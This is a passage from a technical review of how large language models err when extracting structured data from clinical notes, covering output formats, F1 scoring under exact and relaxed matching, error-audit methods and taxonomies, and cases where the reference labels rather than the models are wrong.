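# Errors of large language models in clinical information extraction, and which of them prompting removes

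## The extraction task, the output formats and the scoring

Clinical information extraction converts free-text clinical notes into structured data in the form of labelled stretches of text, codes, or table fields. Clinicians record much of what they know about a patient as prose in admission histories, progress notes and discharge summaries. A database cannot sort or count prose the way it can a column of laboratory values.

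The billing codes that hospitals assign are a structured record of diagnoses, but a poor substitute for information extracted from clinical notes. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, point out that the codes are often inconsistent between institutions, tend to omit secondary diagnoses, and for inpatients often lag behind the treatment. People therefore go back to the notes, which is slow. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, describe extraction as a costly bottleneck in screening patients for studies and in keeping disease registries. Goel, Gueta and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction*, timed people with medical backgrounds as they marked drugs, doses and schedules in discharge summaries. A first pass over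 one document took 17.6 minutes on average.

Large language models, which generate text in response to a written instruction (the prompt), can extract clinical information without anyone first building a specialised system. Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* with GPT-3, an OpenAI model not trained specifically for medicine. Rewriting the prompt removes some of the models' mistakes but not others, and telling which is which requires a fairly exact idea of what a correct output is.

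### Three forms of the task

In span marking, the system marks continuous stretches of the note, called spans, and gives each one a type from a fixed list, the label set. When the types are categories such as diseases, drugs and tests, the task is called named entity recognition (NER).

In field filling, the designer defines the fields and their permitted values in advance (a schema), and the system completes a record for each drug, tumour or patient. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, wanted a record of the drug, dose, frequency, duration and reason for the prescription from a sentence about a patient who took "325 mg of aspirin per day for three years". The system has to link values as well as find them, so in a note with two drugs and two doses, it must match each dose to the right drug.

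In classification, the system reads a sentence or a whole document and returns one value. For each of 380 notes, Mukherjee and colleagues asked 46 models to answer yes or no on whether the patient had each of 29 conditions. *Heart disease risk factors detection from electronic health records* describes an older example, a 2006 competition in which systems sorted patients into five smoking categories, one of them "unknown".

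The same answer can be right in one output format and wrong in another. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, a reader has to infer some diagnoses from a drug or a laboratory result, so a model is right to infer them too. In span marking the same inference would be an error, because the model can only mark words that are in the note. Such details seem to matter a good deal. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), which tested field filling on medical reports in several languages, found that features of the task, such as the complexity of a variable and the variability of the annotations, influenced performance more than model size or prompting strategy did.

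### One note, three formats

Take an invented note of three sentences:

> Denies chest pain. Mother had breast cancer. Started metformin 500 mg.

The most familiar scheme for labelling clinical notes comes from a 2010 competition on hospital notes run by i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), a US research centre. i2b2's *Announcement of Data Release and Call for Participation* (2010) set out three tiers: finding the medical problems, tests and treatments; classifying the status of each problem; and classifying the relations among problems, tests and treatments.

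The split between the first two tiers tends to confuse newcomers. Annotators mark "chest pain" as a problem even when the patient denies it, and record its status separately as "absent". Kim, Riloff and Meystre (2011), in *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes*, list the six statuses: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, and not associated with the patient. The worked examples in *A context-blocks model for identifying clinical relationships in patient records* include a family history of coronary artery disease, which is a problem with the status "associated with someone else". The mother's breast cancer is annotated the same way. Anyone who reads only the spans will wrongly conclude that the patient has chest pain and breast cancer.

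Statuses of this last kind are rare. Of the 18,550 problem mentions in the 2010 test set, Kim and colleagues counted 70% as present, 19% as absent and under 1% as belonging to someone else. A system that credited every relative's disease to the patient would therefore lose less than one percentage point of accuracy, which is a reason to distrust overall accuracy here. (The public release has also shrunk since, from 826 notes to 426 according to *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, so an early "2010 i2b2" score and a later one may rest on different test sets.)

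Suppose the annotation guidelines, the written rules that human annotators follow, exclude doses from treatment spans. The note then has three items, which can be written down in several ways. BIO tagging labels each token (here, a word or punctuation mark) as B for the beginning of an item, I for inside one, or O for outside all items.

```
Denies/O  chest/B-problem  pain/I-problem  ./O
Mother/O  had/O  breast/B-problem  cancer/I-problem  ./O
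Started/O  metformin/B-treatment  500/O  mg/O  ./O
```

Inline markup copies the note and puts tags around the items.

```
Denies <span class="problem">chest pain</span>. Mother had
<span class="problem">breast cancer</span>. Started
<span class="treatment">metformin</span> 500 mg.
```

JSON is a common format for exchanging data between programs. A JSON output lists the extracted items without the rest of the note and can also record each item's status.

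```
[{"text": "chest pain", "type": "problem", "status": "absent"},
 {"text": "breast cancer", "type": "problem",
  "status": "associated with someone else"},
 {"text": "metformin", "type": "treatment"}]
```

A field-filling schema would keep the dose, in a field of its own beside the drug name.

The formats differ in how much output they require and in what can go wrong. With BIO tags or inline markup, the output grows with the length of the note, while a JSON list grows only with the number and length of the items. But the list doesn't record positions, so if "chest pain" occurs twice in a note, once denied and once reported, the text field alone doesn't show which occurrence was extracted. Asking for character positions instead (54 to 62 for "metformin", for example) works badly. In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) compared the formats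 on non-clinical text in thirteen languages. On F1, a combined measure of missed and spurious items, the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B reached 82.8% with inline tags, 81.7% with JSON and 27.7% with character positions.

### Four ways to get the note wrong

A model might return "metformin" with the type "medication". That type is sensible, but the label set has only problem, treatment and test, and a program that loads the results cannot handle a fourth type. Constrained decoding, which restricts generation to output that fits a given schema, can prevent this.

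The model might instead return "metformin 500 mg" as the treatment. It has found the right item but included too much text, which is a boundary error. This counts as an error only because the guideline excludes doses. If the guideline included them, "metformin" alone would be wrong.

A third possibility is that the model correctly marks the words "breast cancer" as a problem but gives them the status "present", which attributes the cancer to the wrong person. A research database would then record this patient as having cancer.

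Finally, the model might add "diabetes" to the list of problems, although the note contains no diagnosis. Most people who take metformin have type 2 diabetes, but doctors also prescribe the drug for prediabetes and polycystic ovary syndrome. An extracted fact that the note neither states nor entails is an unsupported inference, even if it is clinically plausible.

### Generative models and token classifiers

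Before generative models, the standard tool for clinical NER was a token classifier such as BioClinicalBERT, which is pretrained on hospital notes and then fine-tuned on annotated examples. It assigns one label to each token of the input, so its output is already aligned with the note, and it cannot produce a word that is absent from the note or a label outside its list. GPT-4 and its successors write new text, which must then be mapped back onto the note. Agrawal and colleagues call the program that does this a resolver. Goel and colleagues' resolver parsed the model's output and searched the original document for each item, allowing small spelling differences so that a correctly spelled drug name could still match a misspelling in the note. It discarded whatever it could not parse or place, so a model could find the right drug and still get no credit for it.

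Generative models can still outperform classifiers at extraction after fine-tuning. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) compared two BERT classifiers with nine open-weight generative models on published Japanese case reports, using 113 categories. With a prompt alone, the best generative model reached an F1 of 0.337, against about 0.84 for the classifiers. After fine-tuning on the same training documents, the eight larger generative models reached 0.882 to 0.914. When output was capped at 900 tokens, however, long lists of items were cut off, a problem token classifiers don't have, and the same eight models scored between 0.817 and 0.830, slightly below the classifiers.

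### What goes into a prompt

Without fine-tuning, the prompt has to carry everything the model needs to know about the local conventions. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving large language models for clinical named entity recognition via prompt engineering*, built theirs in layers: a task description with format instructions, then entity definitions and rules from the annotation guidelines, then extra rules for errors they had seen on training data, then worked examples. One of the extra rules reads "Consultation procedures should not be annotated as tests", because the models kept doing so. For the invented note, the parts might look like this:

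| Part of the prompt | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Task description | Find every medical problem, treatment and test in the note. |
| Label definitions | A problem is an abnormal observation about a person's body or mind, or a disease. |
| Guidelines | Leave doses out of treatments. Mark a problem even if the patient denies it, and give its status. |
| Examples | For "No fever", return "fever" as a problem with the status "absent". |
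| Format instructions | Return a JSON list with the fields text, type and status, and nothing else. |

Zero-shot prompts contain no worked examples, and few-shot prompts contain a small number. Hu and colleagues used zero, one or five examples. Models do not always follow format instructions. Mukherjee and colleagues told their models to end each answer with yes or no, but some did not, so a second model was needed to read the answers.

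### Scoring the output

To score a system, researchers compare its output with reference labels, the annotations that people have made on the same notes (also called the gold standard). An item that matches a reference item is a true positive. An item with no counterpart in the reference is a false positive, and a reference item that the system failed to produce is a false negative. A true negative is a correct "no". It makes sense when the task is a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, but in span marking nobody can usefully count the stretches of text that a system was right to leave alone, and the usual measures do without it:

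- Precision is the share of the system's items that are correct: TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall is the share of the reference items that the system found: TP / (TP + FN).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either one is low.

What counts as a match is a separate decision. Hu and colleagues follow the 2010 competition and report two versions. Exact match requires the same type and the same span edges as the reference. Relaxed match requires the same type and any overlap in the text. Suppose a model returns four items for the invented note, whose reference has three:

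| Model output | Exact match | Relaxed match |
|---|---|---|
| chest pain, problem | true positive | true positive |
| breast cancer, problem | true positive | true positive |
| metformin 500 mg, treatment | false positive, plus a false negative for "metformin" | true positive |
| diabetes, problem | false positive | false positive |

Under exact match there are two true positives, two false positives and one false negative, so precision is 2/4 = 0.50, recall is 2/3 = 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. Under relaxed match precision is 3/4 = 0.75, recall is 3/3 = 1 and F1 is 0.86. The scores differ because of one boundary error, which exact match counts as both a false positive and a false negative. Neither set of scores would change if the model had attributed the mother's cancer to the patient, because they cover only spans and types. Status therefore needs its own score, as does linking in field filling.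 The system that Goel and colleagues built on Google's PaLM 2 had an F1 of 0.804 for finding the fields of a prescription and 0.752 when each field also had to be linked to the right drug.

The gap between exact and relaxed match can be just as wide on real systems. Hu and colleagues tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on synthetic discharge summaries, using their full prompt and five examples, and got an F1 of 0.593 under exact match and 0.861 under relaxed match. BioClinicalBERT scored 0.785 and 0.901. GPT-4 trailed by 0.19 under exact match but only 0.04 under relaxed match, so most of its apparent deficit on these notes came from span boundaries.

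F1 also does not show whether a model mostly misses items or reports extra ones. In the yes-or-no task of Mukherjee and colleagues, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same F1, 70.3% and 71.2%. GPT-4 had a precision of 83.1% and a recall of 60.9%, so it mostly missed conditions. Llama had a precision of 65.1% and a recall of 78.5%, so it more often reported conditions that the annotators had not. One very small model in the study had a recall of 100% and a precision of 15.1%, roughly the result of answering yes to everything.

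The usual F1 can also hide errors on rare labels, because it pools all items (a micro-average) and common labels dominate the result. The system that Kim and colleagues entered in the 2010 competition had a pooled F1 of 93% on problem status but found only 22% of the "conditional" cases. A macro-average, the mean of the F1 scores for each label, gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

Papers also define "relaxed" matching differently. Han and colleagues accept a match when the labels agree and one text span contains the other. They first merge repeated mentions within a sentence, which cut their test set from 15,119 items to 12,919. Semin and colleagues give partial credit by the number of overlapping characters. If a model extracts "metformin 500 mg" and the reference is "metformin", their measure gives a precision of 9/16, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.72. Exact match would give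 the same answer a score of 0, and Han and colleagues' relaxed match would give it a score of 1. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore come largely from the scoring script rather than the models.

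## How an error audit is carried out

An F1 score shows how often a system disagrees with its reference labels, but somebody has to read the mistakes to learn what they are, where they come from and how much they matter. An error audit is a structured way to do this. The auditors choose a unit to count, align the output with the reference, draw a sample, sort it by written definitions, check that they agree with one another, and resolve any disagreements. How they carry out each step affects the results, so two audits of the same model can differ considerably on its main errors.

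### The unit and the alignment

*A Taxonomy for Advancing Systematic Error Analysis* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which researchers evaluate clinical extraction: concept, sentence, document and patient. The right level depends on the purpose. The patient level may be enough for finding everyone with a disease, but dating the disease's first appearance requires a finer level. Auditors can also count by token or by schema field.

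In the earlier invented note ("Denies chest pain. Mother had breast cancer. Started metformin 500 mg."), a model might mark "metformin 500 mg" as the treatment and give the mother's cancer the status "present". Counting by token gives two errors in 14 ("500" and "mg") and leaves out the wrong status. Counting by item gives one wrong span out of three and one wrong status. Counting by patient gives only one error, a false cancer diagnosis, because the patient does take metformin and including the dose does no harm.

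Clinicians copy passages from one note to the next, so one misread sentence can produce the same error a dozen times. Auditors can count each repeated error once to learn how varied the errors are, but they have to count every repeat to learn how often a user would encounter an error.

Next, a program pairs each extracted item with its counterpart in the reference. If it accepts only exact matches, it will count each boundary error as a spurious item and a missed one. It is more informative to pair the exact matches first, then pair leftover items that overlap, and count only the remainder as missed or spurious. In field filling, the program also needs a key, the field it uses to align records. If a model swaps the doses of two drugs, a program that aligns the records by drug name will report two wrong doses, and one that aligns them by dose will report two wrong drugs.

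### Drawing the sample

Auditors usually read only the cases where the model's output disagrees with the reference, because in a good system almost everything else is correct. They therefore miss any error that the model and the reference share. Suppose a note says "Mother had breast cancer," and both the model and the annotator overlook "Mother had" and record the cancer as present. The scoring script counts a true positive, and the auditors never see the case. Shared errors are likely wherever a passage confuses both people and models, and even more likely if the annotators made the reference by correcting a model's draft. To find some of these errors, auditors can also check a random sample of the agreed cases against the notes.

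False positives and false negatives often need separate samples. Fu and colleagues asked three outside institutions to draw about 50 errors each, ideally half of each kind. This provides enough of the rarer kind to examine, but the sample's mix differs from that of the full set of errors. The team's own data had 2,580 false positives and 224 false negatives. If 10 of 25 sampled false negatives belonged to one error type, and none of 25 sampled false positives did, that type would make up 20% of the sample but only about 3% of all errors. Auditors who sample this way have to weight each half by its share of all errors before they rank the types.

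Reviewers also need to see enough of the note to classify an error. At one of the three institutions, privacy rules limited them to single sentences, and they could not classify 11 of the errors (22%). In the team's internal review, reviewers could not classify about 1% of the errors.

### Three ways to classify an error

The simplest scheme has four categories: correct, wrong, missing and boundary. It is quick to apply, requires little clinical knowledge, and suits almost any extraction task. But "wrong" covers both a real item given the wrong type and an item the model made up, and none of the categories shows why the error occurred.

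Volkanovska (2025), in *A Study of Errors in the Output of Large Language Models*, proposed an error scheme for generative models. Because these models can invent labels as well as items, the scheme classifies each incorrect prediction by whether its span is in the reference and whether its label is on the permitted list. A span in the reference with a permitted but wrong label is a "source of confusion". A permitted label on a span that the annotators did not mark is a "possible candidate". An invented label is a "new category" if the span is in the reference and "pure noise" if it is not. The scheme counts missed items separately.

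A script can do all this sorting, so the scheme is easy to run on large outputs. Volkanovska applied it to 7,762 prompts run on four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1). The texts were scientific writing on climate and biodiversity, not clinical notes. Invented labels were rare. On the biodiversity texts, the two larger models produced four invented labels. The two smaller models produced six for valid spans and more than 15 others, which they attached to 56 invalid spans.

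The possible candidates are therefore the most interesting items, but the scheme has no separate class for boundary errors. A span that is one word too long counts as a possible candidate, and the correct span counts as missed. The items that the models most often missed included "species", "tree" and "plant", which they had extracted as parts of longer phrases. Only a human reader can tell these boundary errors from other candidates, such as "guinea pig" and "termites" under the label "organism", which look like entities that the annotators missed.

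The third scheme, from Fu and colleagues, sorts errors by cause into 43 classes, in broad groups such as contextual, linguistic, logic and annotation errors. A later study used a trimmed version, and its supplement, *Error Prompt Guideline*, gives definitions and examples for each class. A negation error is a false positive from a phrase like "No history of confusion". "Exclusion" means that the term appears in a context that does not describe the patient's condition, as in "Fall prevention education" or "High risk for falls". "Implied inference" means that the system misses something the note expresses indirectly, such as a fall described as "landing flat on his back".

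An implied-inference error is mostly a failure to draw a conclusion that the annotators drew. The term is easy to confuse with the opposite mistake, an unsupported inference, such as adding diabetes because the patient takes metformin.

Here is how five errors come out under each scheme. The first four are from the invented note.

| Error | Four types | Volkanovska | MedError version of the taxonomy |
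|---|---|---|---|
| "metformin 500 mg" marked as a treatment | boundary | possible candidate, with "metformin" missed | no clear class |
| "metformin" labelled "medication" | wrong | new category | no clear class |
| "diabetes" added as a problem | wrong | possible candidate | no clear class |
| mother's breast cancer given as present | correct on span and type | perfect match | subject (family member) |
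| "landing flat on his back" not reported as a fall | missing | missed | implied inference |

Of the three taxonomies, only the causal one covers the error about the mother's cancer, which is probably the most serious in the table. It originally had no suitable categories for the three errors most typical of generative output, because its developers built it largely on the mistakes of older systems. They have since extended it. The documentation for *MedError*, a free tool from the Open Health Natural Language Processing (OHNLP) consortium, now lists hallucination, over-extraction and a group for failures specific to language models, such as verbosity and inconsistency.

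If an audit is meant to guide changes to a prompt, it seems sensible to give each error both a mechanical label that a script can assign and a causal label from a person who has read the note.

### Reviewers, agreement and adjudication

Deciding what caused an error requires judgement, so at least two people should label part of the sample independently. Two experienced informaticians did this for Fu and colleagues, reaching an F1 between reviewers of 0.71 and then 0.75, above the preset minimum of 0.7. They disagreed most often over exclusion, missing annotations and implied inference. They resolved their disagreements in three rounds of meetings, rewriting definitions during the process.

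Some disputes about why a system made an error can't be settled from its output. In the team's example, a system failed to extract confusion from a sentence in which the family reported that the patient was fine at 10 a.m. and confused by 3 p.m. The system may have misinterpreted who was speaking, or it may have misinterpreted the statement that the patient had been fine. Both explanations are reasonable.

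Raw agreement can overstate how consistently reviewers classify errors when one type dominates, because they will often agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers each call 70% of errors "missing" and 30% "wrong", and agree on 80 errors out of 100. By chance alone they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

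After measuring agreement, the reviewers discuss their differences or pass them to a third person, who assigns the final label. The agreement figure to publish is the one from before this discussion, because it shows how closely another team could expect to reproduce the labels using only the written definitions.

### What MedError found

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) later used the trimmed taxonomy in *MedError*. They ran four existing extraction systems on 4,237 annotated notes from three hospital organisations (UT Physicians, Memorial Hermann and Texas Children's Hospital) and collected 1,187 errors after removing duplicates. Of these, 707 were false positives and 480 false negatives. The reviewers found 25 classes of error across 48 clinical concepts, and the most frequent classes were implied inference, negation and exclusion.

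The mix of errors varied with the subject. Functional status (walking, dressing, getting from bed to chair and similar abilities) accounted for 552 errors, cognitive status for 481, and social circumstances such as smoking and food insecurity for 154. Many of the functional status errors were implied inferences, because clinicians describe these abilities in many ways. For patients who needed help with transferring, false negatives greatly outnumbered false positives. False positives were more varied for falls, since "fall" has several meanings.

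These errors came from two rule-based systems and two transformer models trained for the task, not from prompted language models, so the audit is better evidence about the method than about current models. The team had moved the four systems from the Mayo Clinic and the University of Kentucky to hospitals with different records and writing habits. A rule that searches for the word "confusion" makes different errors from a prompted model, and there is little reason to expect the same ranking from GPT-4o or its successors.

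The ranking also leaves out faulty reference labels, because Liu and colleagues dropped the annotation-error class to concentrate on the systems' mistakes. This affects any comparison with the earlier work by Fu and colleagues, in which missing annotations made up 58% of 2,804 errors and negation another 22%.

### Can a language model do the classifying?

Reading 1,187 errors is slow work, so Liu and colleagues also tested whether six language models could assign the classes. The study's *Prompt template* supplied the definitions, the sentence, the system's prediction, and whether it was a false positive or a false negative. In one example the system had reported a fall because the author line of a note contained the surname Fell, and the model correctly chose "homonym". F1 against the human labels was as follows:

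| Model | 26 classes | 15 classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.505 | 0.637 |
| o1 | 0.378 | 0.531 |
| o3-mini | 0.338 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.379 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.118 | 0.205 |

GPT-4o's overall scores equal the average of its scores on the three subject areas, weighted by the number of errors in each. Plain accuracy would also equal this weighted average, so GPT-4o appears to have chosen the reviewers' class for about 600 of the 1,187 errors. With 15 broader classes, it matched the reviewers on about 756.

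This is too low for counting error types automatically. If a third to a half of the labels are wrong, an error type can rise in the ranking just because the model overuses that label, and a fall in "negation" errors after a change of prompt may only reflect a change in how the classifier assigns labels. Automatic classification may be even less reliable for errors made by prompted language models, which leave no visible trace of why they produced an output. All six models explained errors from rule-based systems better than errors from transformers, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the visible trace that rules leave.

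All six models are old, and current ones would probably score higher. But part of the difficulty lies in the labels. The human reviewers had an agreement ratio of 0.60 in the first phase and 0.68 in the second, so a perfect score against their final labels would partly reflect how one team resolved ambiguous cases. Fewer classes and clearer definitions may help as much as a better model. For now, the MedError tool takes a reasonable approach, in which a model suggests a class with its reasons and a person can overrule it. Relying on the suggestions without review would first require testing them on a few hundred errors that people have labelled.

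### Type, source and severity

An audit should report the type, source and severity of each error separately. The type is what went wrong in the output. The source is where the fault lies, which may be the model, the reference label, an unclear guideline, the note or the scoring program. The severity is what could happen if somebody relied on the output. The three vary independently. For example, a boundary error that adds "500 mg" to a drug name is usually harmless, but one that cuts "no" from "no metastases" reverses the meaning.

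Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, reviewed the severity of model errors on the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The task was a form of field filling in which models read a patient's whole record and answered questions with fixed options, such as which breast the tumour was in. An automatic grader marked 95.3% of the 1,664 answers from the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, as right and the other 78 as wrong.

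A breast oncologist then read the 78 flagged answers in random order, with the patient record but without the reference labels, and sorted them as follows:

| Verdict on the flagged answer | Answers | Share of all 1,664 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after all | 15 | 0.9% |
| Clinically insignificant error | 15 | 0.9% |
| Clinically significant error | 48 | 2.9% |

An error was "significant" if it could influence diagnostic reasoning, treatment or patient management. Almost a fifth of the apparent errors were not errors, and about three quarters of the 63 real ones could have affected care, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

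Like any audit restricted to disagreements, the review could not find errors in answers that the grader had accepted. Nobody reread those 1,586 answers, and if 1% were wrong, there would be about 16 more errors. The oncologist who did the review had also made the reference labels, so the same misreading could easily occur twice. When the oncologist labelled the records again after two months, the answers matched for 87.4% of 1,927 questions, and the team excluded the rest. That made the reference more reliable, but it probably also removed many of the hardest questions, on which a model would be more likely to fail. Because there was only one reviewer, agreement could not be measured on severity, which is arguably the most subjective of the three judgements.

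Saukkoriipi and colleagues also asked every question in a second wording with the same meaning. In 38 cases, the grader marked one answer right and the other wrong. The oncologist's review reduced these to 35, of which 16 had a clinically significant error in the wrong answer and 19 had an insignificant one. So for about 1% of the questions, the wording determined whether the user got the right answer or a potentially harmful one.

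With the second wording, accuracy was 94.2% and 96 answers were flagged, up from 78. Flagging differed between the two wordings on exactly 38 questions, so the published figures imply that 68 questions were flagged under both. The new wording therefore corrected 10 of the original 78 errors and introduced 28 new ones. Most of this model's original errors remained, and an auditor who looked only at the 10 corrected answers would have thought the new wording was an improvement.

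### How many errors are enough?

An audit of an accurate system finds few errors to study. *Dementia-R1* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to extract three scores from the notes of a Korean memory-disorder cohort: the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE, 0 to 30), the Global Deterioration Scale (GDS, 1 to 7) and the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR, 0 to 3). The scores were used to train another model that predicts dementia. A clinician first checked all three scores in 200 random notes and found 9 errors in 600 slots. In a second round, the team drew 200 notes for each score, again giving 600 slots, and found 11 errors.

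The samples were drawn at random from all slots, both right and wrong, so the audit gives a direct estimate of the error rate, 11/600 or 1.83%. The clinician checked them against the notes rather than existing labels, and could therefore catch errors that a comparison with those labels would have missed.

The uncertainty of that estimate is easy to work out. For a proportion p from n cases, the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when errors are few, is

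```
[ p + z²/2n  ±  z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)
```

With p = 0.0183, n = 600 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.3%. That is enough to call the extractor accurate, though the upper end is more than three times the lower.

The types are another matter. The team sorted the 11 errors into three groups:

| Type | Errors | Share of the 11 | 95% interval for the share |
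|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: a value where the note has only the name of the test | 3 | 27% | 10% to 57% |
| False negative: a value that the extractor missed | 4 | 36% | 15% to 65% |
| Misattribution: a value from the wrong scale | 4 | 36% | 15% to 65% |

The intervals overlap almost entirely, so any of the three types could be the most common in the full set of notes. The difference between the two scores is also uncertain. The clinician found 6 errors for the MMSE and 1 for the CDR, in 200 slots each. If the true error rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. CDR scores are also much less common in these records, so more of the CDR slots were probably empty and therefore easy to get right.

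Kim, Hwang and colleagues describe the errors as random and not systematic, but 11 cases are too few to establish this. Some of the errors look quite repeatable. The abbreviation GDS also stands for the Geriatric Depression Scale, and the extractor confused the two meanings. In the first round, it had read a verbal fluency result, "8 / 30 secs", as an MMSE score of 30, and had assigned a score to the date of a laboratory test listed just below the score. A line in the prompt might well prevent the confusion over GDS. A handful of cases is enough to suggest adding that line, but far too few to measure its benefit.

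The errors hardly mattered for the team's own purpose. When the researchers deliberately corrupted 70% of the extracted scores in a subset of the training data, the final model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, fell only from 0.7945 to 0.7902. A fabricated MMSE score in a patient's chart would be more serious, so a severity rating applies only to the use the auditors had in mind.

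Suppose a revised prompt fixed all four misattributions in the same 600 slots and introduced no new errors. If the revision had no real effect and changes were equally likely in either direction, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight, so even this perfect result would be weak evidence that the revision helped. The clinician would have to check about 5,450 slots to collect 100 errors at a rate of 1.83%. If one type made up 36% of those errors, the interval for its share would be 27% to 46%, which is about the minimum precision needed to rank error types.

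## Apparent errors that come from the reference labels

The oncologist's review in the Finnish study showed that when a model disagrees with the reference labels, the labels are sometimes wrong.

A scoring script may count a false positive even when a model correctly lists "metformin" as a treatment in the invented note. The annotator may have overlooked the drug or given it the wrong type. The guidelines may limit annotation to drugs given in hospital, a convention that can't be inferred from the note. Or the note may contradict itself, with "Started metformin" in one paragraph and "metformin not started" in another, and the annotator relied on the second. Annotator mistakes can be fixed by correcting the label, and a hidden convention can be added to the prompt. A contradictory note needs a schema that can record the conflict.

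### Items that annotators missed or mistyped

Vedula, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction*, trained small BERT classifiers on labels produced by larger models, a technique called distillation. They tested the classifiers on finding medications in discharge summaries, symptoms in oncology notes, and diseases in biomedical abstracts. For each task, two medical students reviewed a random sample of about 170 false positives and false negatives, and both judged 90 of these. They rated each model label as incorrect, partially correct (it overlapped the reference item) or correct (the reference was wrong).

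| Sampled errors | Number | Model correct | Partially correct | Model incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, false positives | 78 | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| Medications, false positives | 116 | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Diseases, false positives | 120 | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| Symptoms, false negatives | 91 | 2% | 16% | 81% |
| Medications, false negatives | 57 | 21% | 14% | 65% |
| Diseases, false negatives | 49 | 4% | 39% | 57% |

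Across the three tasks, the model was right in 225 of 314 apparent false positives (72%) but only 16 of 197 apparent false negatives (8%). This pattern is consistent with annotators mostly overlooking items and seldom marking things that are not there. Such omissions lower the measured precision. The best medication classifier had a measured precision of 0.89, but if 63% of its false positives were really correct, its actual precision was about 0.96.

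The audit is better evidence about the datasets than about prompted models. Vedula and colleagues audited the best model for each task but didn't name it. Judging by F1, it would be a BERT classifier for medications and diseases, and GPT-4o combined with Gemini 1.5 Flash for symptoms. The students' agreement was lowest on symptoms (a kappa of 0.67, against 0.86 for medications and 0.88 for diseases), which is also where they sided with the model most often. What counts as a symptom depends partly on the definition used. For example, one sampled false positive was "sepsis", which the study's supplement treats as a diagnosis that the model confused with a symptom.

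The shares are quite different in other datasets. On biomedical passages, *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) attributes 17.3% of apparent false positives to missing reference labels. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026) reverses the pattern, with label errors more common among the sampled false negatives than the false positives. A classifier trained for cancer registries sorted 418,516 pathology reports by whether they contained a reportable finding, with 25,448 false positives and 478 false negatives. The researchers read 30 of each. They found nothing reportable in 26 of the false negatives, some of which contained phrases like "Negative for malignant cells". Of the false positives, 9 clearly did describe something reportable.

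False negatives were the rarer error there, which probably explains why faulty labels made up so many of them. If a model is wrong on a share e of yes-or-no questions and the reference is independently wrong on a share r, the reference is at fault in this fraction of their disagreements:

```
r(1 − e) / [ r(1 − e) + e(1 − r) ]
```

If 2% of the reference labels are wrong, those labels account for 16% of the apparent errors of a model that errs on 10% of the questions, 50% for a model that errs on 2%, and 80% for one that errs on 0.5%. When a very accurate model is audited against an old dataset, most of the apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the dataset.

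Using a second annotator reduces label errors but does not eliminate them. In *Beyond human gold standards*, two reviewers and an adjudicator had classified 1,020 published trial abstracts by whether the trial tested a drug. At least four language models disagreed with the human label for 88 abstracts, and the researchers changed 38 of those labels. The two reviewers had originally disagreed on the vast majority of the contested abstracts, so a record of such disagreements is a useful guide to which labels to recheck.

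### Conventions that the text does not reveal

Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, used GPT-5.2 to fill a schema of 193 nursing observations from synthetic nurse-patient transcripts. The model filled in "secondary diagnosis" 61 times, but the field appears only 3 times in the reference labels. The annotators presumably applied it more narrowly than its name suggests.

The reference also wrote some field identifiers with a leading zero ("03" for 3). This more trivial convention caused more errors, accounting for 159 of the 608 false positives and 147 of the 485 false negatives. If removing the zeros turned all 147 missed items into matches, F1 would rise from 0.80 to about 0.86 with no change to the prompt.

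The CLIP dataset has a convention that matters more clinically, in which the same sentence can be a patient instruction in one part of a note and not in another. Mullenbach, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2021) had physicians mark follow-up actions in 718 discharge notes of intensive care patients. A sentence can have one or more of seven labels, such as appointment, medication or patient instructions. At first, the annotators were supposed to label only patient-specific instructions and leave out general advice, such as calling the doctor about a fever. This proved too ambiguous, so the team had a script label every sentence under the headers "Followup instructions" and "Discharge instructions" as a patient instruction.

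*Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan, 2026) tested five models on CLIP's 100 test notes. The models first decided whether each sentence called for action, then sorted the actionable sentences into the seven categories. The table compares their F1 scores with those of the best BERT classifier that Mullenbach and colleagues trained on CLIP in the 2021 paper.

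| Model | Any action | Mean of seven categories | Patient instructions | Medication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 0.866 | 0.668 | 0.841 | 0.668 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.813 | 0.570 | 0.771 | 0.405 |
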